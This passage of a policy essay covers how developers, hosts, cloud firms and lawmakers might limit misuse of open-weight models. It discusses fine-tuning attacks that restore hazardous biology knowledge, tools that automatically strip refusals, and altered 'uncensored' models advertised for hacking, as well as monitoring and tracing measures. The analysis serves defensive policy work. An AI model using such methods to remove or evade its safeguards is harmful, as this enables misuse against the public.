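Filtering needs a separate chart because it is meant to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, not to preserve its refusals. That chart could measure resistance as the number of training steps needed to restore hazardous biology knowledge. At four of the learning rates that Rosati and colleagues tried on a Llama 3.1 model, this took 23 to 33 steps with circuit breakers and 66 to 126 with TAR. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps in their developers' own tests, with almost no loss of general ability. The models and attacks were different, so the exact distance between the points means little, but only a very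 large error would reverse their order.

### Which losses people would accept

Some loss of capability may be reasonable in a narrow and dangerous field. Most people never ask a model how to modify a virus, and the few who need to know could use a specialised model whose provider checks its customers. If filtering made a pandemic even slightly less likely, that benefit would far outweigh having a somewhat worse virology assistant.

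Casper and colleagues conclude from current work that filtering training data can give durable protection when it covers a whole domain of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche topic. A developer may therefore have to remove much more than the dangerous material. The loss could be greatest for doctors in places with few specialists, who have the most to gain from a free model that runs locally. I would still accept this loss for the most hazardous biology, because the harm could be enormous and doctors can recover some of the missing knowledge by putting documents in the prompt. The case for filtering is much weaker in cybersecurity, where defenders use the same knowledge to protect a great many systems.

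Competition sets a tighter limit on how much capability a developer can give up, roughly equal to its model's lead over the best unprotected rival. If the model is 4 points ahead, a defence that lowers its score by 1 point leaves it in front, but one that lowers it by 12 puts it 8 points behind. Ordinary users and wrongdoers then both have a good reason to choose the rival, so the defence protects almost nobody.

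This objection is strong against TAR and SpecDef, since customers would quickly notice a large drop in quality or a model that resisted fine-tuning. It is weaker against filtering, because someone choosing a coding assistant is unlikely to care that it knows little virology. But an attacker who wants hazardous biological knowledge needs only one capable model whose developer didn't filter.

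## Controls outside the model

A developer can't stop a less careful rival from publishing an unprotected model, but governments, hosting sites and cloud companies can sometimes intervene. Their best opportunity is before release, while the model's developer still holds the only copies of the weights.

### Before the weights leave

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could switch off an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

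A tampering test shows the developer how dangerous an altered version of its model could be while it can still change its release plan. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing, but they object that it then judged the results by its own standards. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, so OpenAI's caution did little to limit what people could download.

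A reassuring result can also go out of date. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning or longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. The developer of a closed model can add restrictions in response, but an open-weight developer has to allow for such improvements in advance.

Under staged access, the developer first offers the model to a small group, or through its own interface, to see what real users try to do with it. It publishes the weights later if nothing alarming happens. During this period, it might sell unrestricted fine-tuning to see what people would do with the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that wrongdoers would have little reason to disguise their training data if the developer wasn't blocking anything. But a wrongdoer who expects the weights to be published in a month could wait for them instead of using the developer's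 service.

Small trials also miss rare misuse. If a share *q* of users would do something dangerous, the chance that a trial with *n* users includes at least one of them is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one user in 100,000 is dangerous, a trial of 2,000 people has about a 2% chance of including at least one such user, and a trial of 100,000 has about a 63% chance. The developer would still have to notice what that person was doing.

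Some intermediate forms of release give users only part of the model. One is split deployment, in which the user's computer runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. The two machines have to exchange data for every token. If each exchange took a twentieth of a second, a 500-token answer would take an extra 25 seconds. Casper and colleagues say that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody knows how much harder this becomes when the model is larger or the developer hides more of it.

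A developer could instead publish encrypted weights that work only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many. A developer could also tie a model to particular secure chips, but requiring special hardware would exclude many of the people open release is supposed to help.

A developer can keep the weights private, as Anthropic does with the cybersecurity models in Project Glasswing, an approach The Next Web describes as the company's alternative to open release. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. Such access would let a hospital or laboratory run a model on its own machines, but one leak would have the same effect as open release. Unlike publishing the weights,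 withholding them is a decision the developer can reverse. In the meantime, however, researchers and small companies go without the model, and the delay achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable one.

### What hosting sites remove

After a model's release, the first place to act is the site that distributes its files. Hugging Face's rules ban content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. These rules don't clearly cover most altered models. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for attacks.

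In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker published his report on 11 November, the maker's account still offered another altered version under a milder description, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other makers still advertised models for attacks, and one claimed that its model had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

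One removal is not enough to show how the company decides what to remove. But if it relies mainly on a model's description, the maker can comply by rewriting the description and uploading the same file.

Testing the models would be harder to evade. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, asked nine popular image models on Hugging Face to undress a computer-generated person, and seven did. Its report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) also describes a prototype that automatically finds apps on the site that can do this. A host could similarly send each language model a set of harmful requests and score the answers, though Casper and colleagues warn that the number and variety of models make testing at this scale difficult. Such a test would also flag every base model that never learned to refuse, along with models that people use for fiction or security research, so the host would still have to decide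 which to ban.

Hugging Face acts quickly when the violation is obvious. In November 2026, security researchers found five repositories on the site that could infect users' computers, including some that attracted downloads by advertising "uncensored" models. *免費本地AI藏致命木* (黃, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had removed all five by 29 November, three days after the attackers activated the malware. Users had downloaded them 2,807 times by then, and the removal did not affect those copies.

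Models that one site bans may reappear on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded image models to Hugging Face after another site banned them under pressure from payment companies. The prospect of losing access can also encourage copying. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* reports that bloggers urged people to save the models they cared about after Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

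Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a large difference between that and free distribution to everyone.

### Companies that run models for others

Most people who use the largest open-weight models need a hosted service or rented machines, so regulators can also act on the companies that provide them. A hosted service can apply the same controls as the developer of a closed model. A cloud company that rents out machines knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not what the model is writing.

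Governments already regulate some rental of computing power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at Chinese AI developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. The rule concerns who gets the computing power, regardless of which model they run on it. A similar rule could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough chips to run or retrain a very large model.

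Liability is another way to make companies careful. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two US bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. If a company sells access to an altered model, a court could treat the missing safeguards as a sign of carelessness. But a victim would first have to find out which service the attacker had used, which is difficult if the service keeps no records.

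These duties would affect a criminal who rents a far stronger model, but not one who runs an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop. The renter could still avoid them by using a stolen account or a company in a country without such rules.

### Tracing a model to its origin

Investigators who find a suspicious model may want to know which release it came from and how someone has changed it since. A developer can help by adding a watermark, a hidden property that identifies the model. Some watermarks alter the choice of words as the model writes, but a user who controls the software can switch these off. Others are part of the weights, either as a slight pattern in the numbers or as an unusual response to a secret prompt. Casper and colleagues report that it is still difficult to make such marks both hard to notice and hard to remove.

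Researchers can also compare the weights directly, without any watermark. Suppose an original model has weights $\theta$, and an alteration adds a small change $\delta$ at right angles to them. The cosine between the old and new weights is:

$$\cos(\theta,\theta+\delta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lVert\delta\rVert^2/\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}$$

If the change is 1% as long as the original list of weights, the cosine is about 0.99995. For two unrelated lists of 8 billion random numbers, it would typically be within about 0.00001 of zero. Real models aren't random lists, and someone could rearrange the weights to hide the match without changing the model's answers, so researchers use more complex statistical tests. Casper and colleagues cite work that reconstructed family trees of models from their weights.

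These methods would improve the censuses of altered models and help developers enforce their licences, but they are less useful for catching wrongdoers. A direct comparison requires the weights, which investigators won't have if the model is on a private computer or behind a website. A secret prompt can work through a website, but only if the watermark has survived the alterations. Even a perfect match identifies only the model, not the user, because everyone who downloaded that release has the same weights. The developer could give each person a differently marked copy, but it would have to register every download, and anyone could pass a copy on.

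### What the law reaches

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation duties. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

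People who alter these models will rarely have the same duties. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. By a common estimate of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on 250,000 tokens would take about $1.5\times10^{17}$ operations. If the original training took $3\times10^{25}$, the threshold would be $10^{25}$, almost 70 million times as many. The rule suits companies that make small adaptations, but it depends on how much computation a change takes, not on how the change affects safety.

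The US executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on developers' cooperation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it directs the Treasury, working with two security agencies, to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government early access to those models for up to 30 days. For an open-weight model, this could be the government's last chance to find a danger while the developer can still withhold the weights. But the order rules out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press notes, so a developer can decline to take part.

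The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Prosecutors could use these laws against someone who does this with an altered model on a private machine, if investigators can find them.

Several US proposals go further, but none had become law by the start of December 2026. The table draws on Crowell & Moring and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

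| Proposal | What it would do | Difficulty with altered models |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (introduced November 2026) | Require a National Security Agency review before release, and again before deployment after "substantial modifications" | Removing refusals may not count as substantial, and an anonymous uploader would probably not ask for a review |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced June 2026) | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier developer's work on a model, or its deployment, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | An order to the developer would not affect downloaded copies |
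| AI Kill Switch Act (planned) | Require certain companies to be able to shut down their AI systems | A developer can't shut down copies on other people's machines |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed in July 2026) | Ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls | Ordinary training software can do the same job |

The SAFE AI Act would address the alteration of models most directly. The number of new altered models rose sharply after a tool that automatically removes safeguards appeared, so restricting such tools might slow the production of new ones, although existing copies would remain. Lawmakers would also have to protect researchers who remove safeguards to test them.

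The American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days for each review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This is a reasonable protection for a company selling a closed model, because the company could still fix a problem that the government raised later. With open weights, the government could not undo the release if it finished its review a week late.

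Congress may change these plans considerably. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that one Democrat is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting.

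Other bills concern where a model comes from. The China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices, and a bill covered in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Neither bill would do much to prevent misuse of an American model with its refusals removed.

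### The dispute over restrictions

The argument over restricting open models intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading US models at far lower cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including through sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, companies published an open letter against restrictions. It had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 soon after (PPC Land, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models.

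Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that altered versions of open-weight models are "difficult to trace or reverse". Its signatories still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They also want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" and warn that closed models concentrate power in a few companies.

Their argument depends on the claim that equal access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The best-known evidence is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. However, ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf has since said that the qualities that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers. The argument would be weaker if closed developers could approve defenders within hours, or let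 them run a model where their evidence is stored.

Basing protections on demonstrated harm also assumes that the harm will become visible in time. Fraudulent messages generated on private computers may never be traced to a model, and the first demonstrated harm from a biological weapon could be a catastrophe.

UK AISI and CAISI have warned that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses. Their warning depends on simulated networks being a fair guide to real ones. If they are, businesses that haven't fixed known security flaws are at risk, even if better-prepared companies benefit from open models.

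Some lawmakers worry more about models that come from China. A congressional report in November warned that ordinary security tests might miss problems in these models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds this warning vague because any AI system could have hidden flaws. It would be more convincing if investigators found such flaws more often in Chinese models than in others. The warning also applies to altered files from unknown uploaders, as the five infected repositories showed.

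Anthropic did not sign the letter. In the company's reply, published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that he did not consider bans on open weights useful. He supports export controls on chips, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). The case for mandatory tests depends on testers being able to identify a dangerous model before release, including what it could do after somebody alters it. Tests such as OpenAI's can rule out some dangers, but a later attacker may have better data, tools or training methods.

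Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't make either side's claims false.

The letter and Anthropic's proposal are partly compatible, because a company can oppose prohibition and still accept tests. They conflict when a model fails a test. A mandatory test makes little difference if the developer may publish the weights anyway, and if the government can stop publication, the test becomes a ban on releasing that model. American law would also have limited power over a Chinese developer. It could require US hosting sites to refuse untested weights, but the developer could publish them elsewhere.
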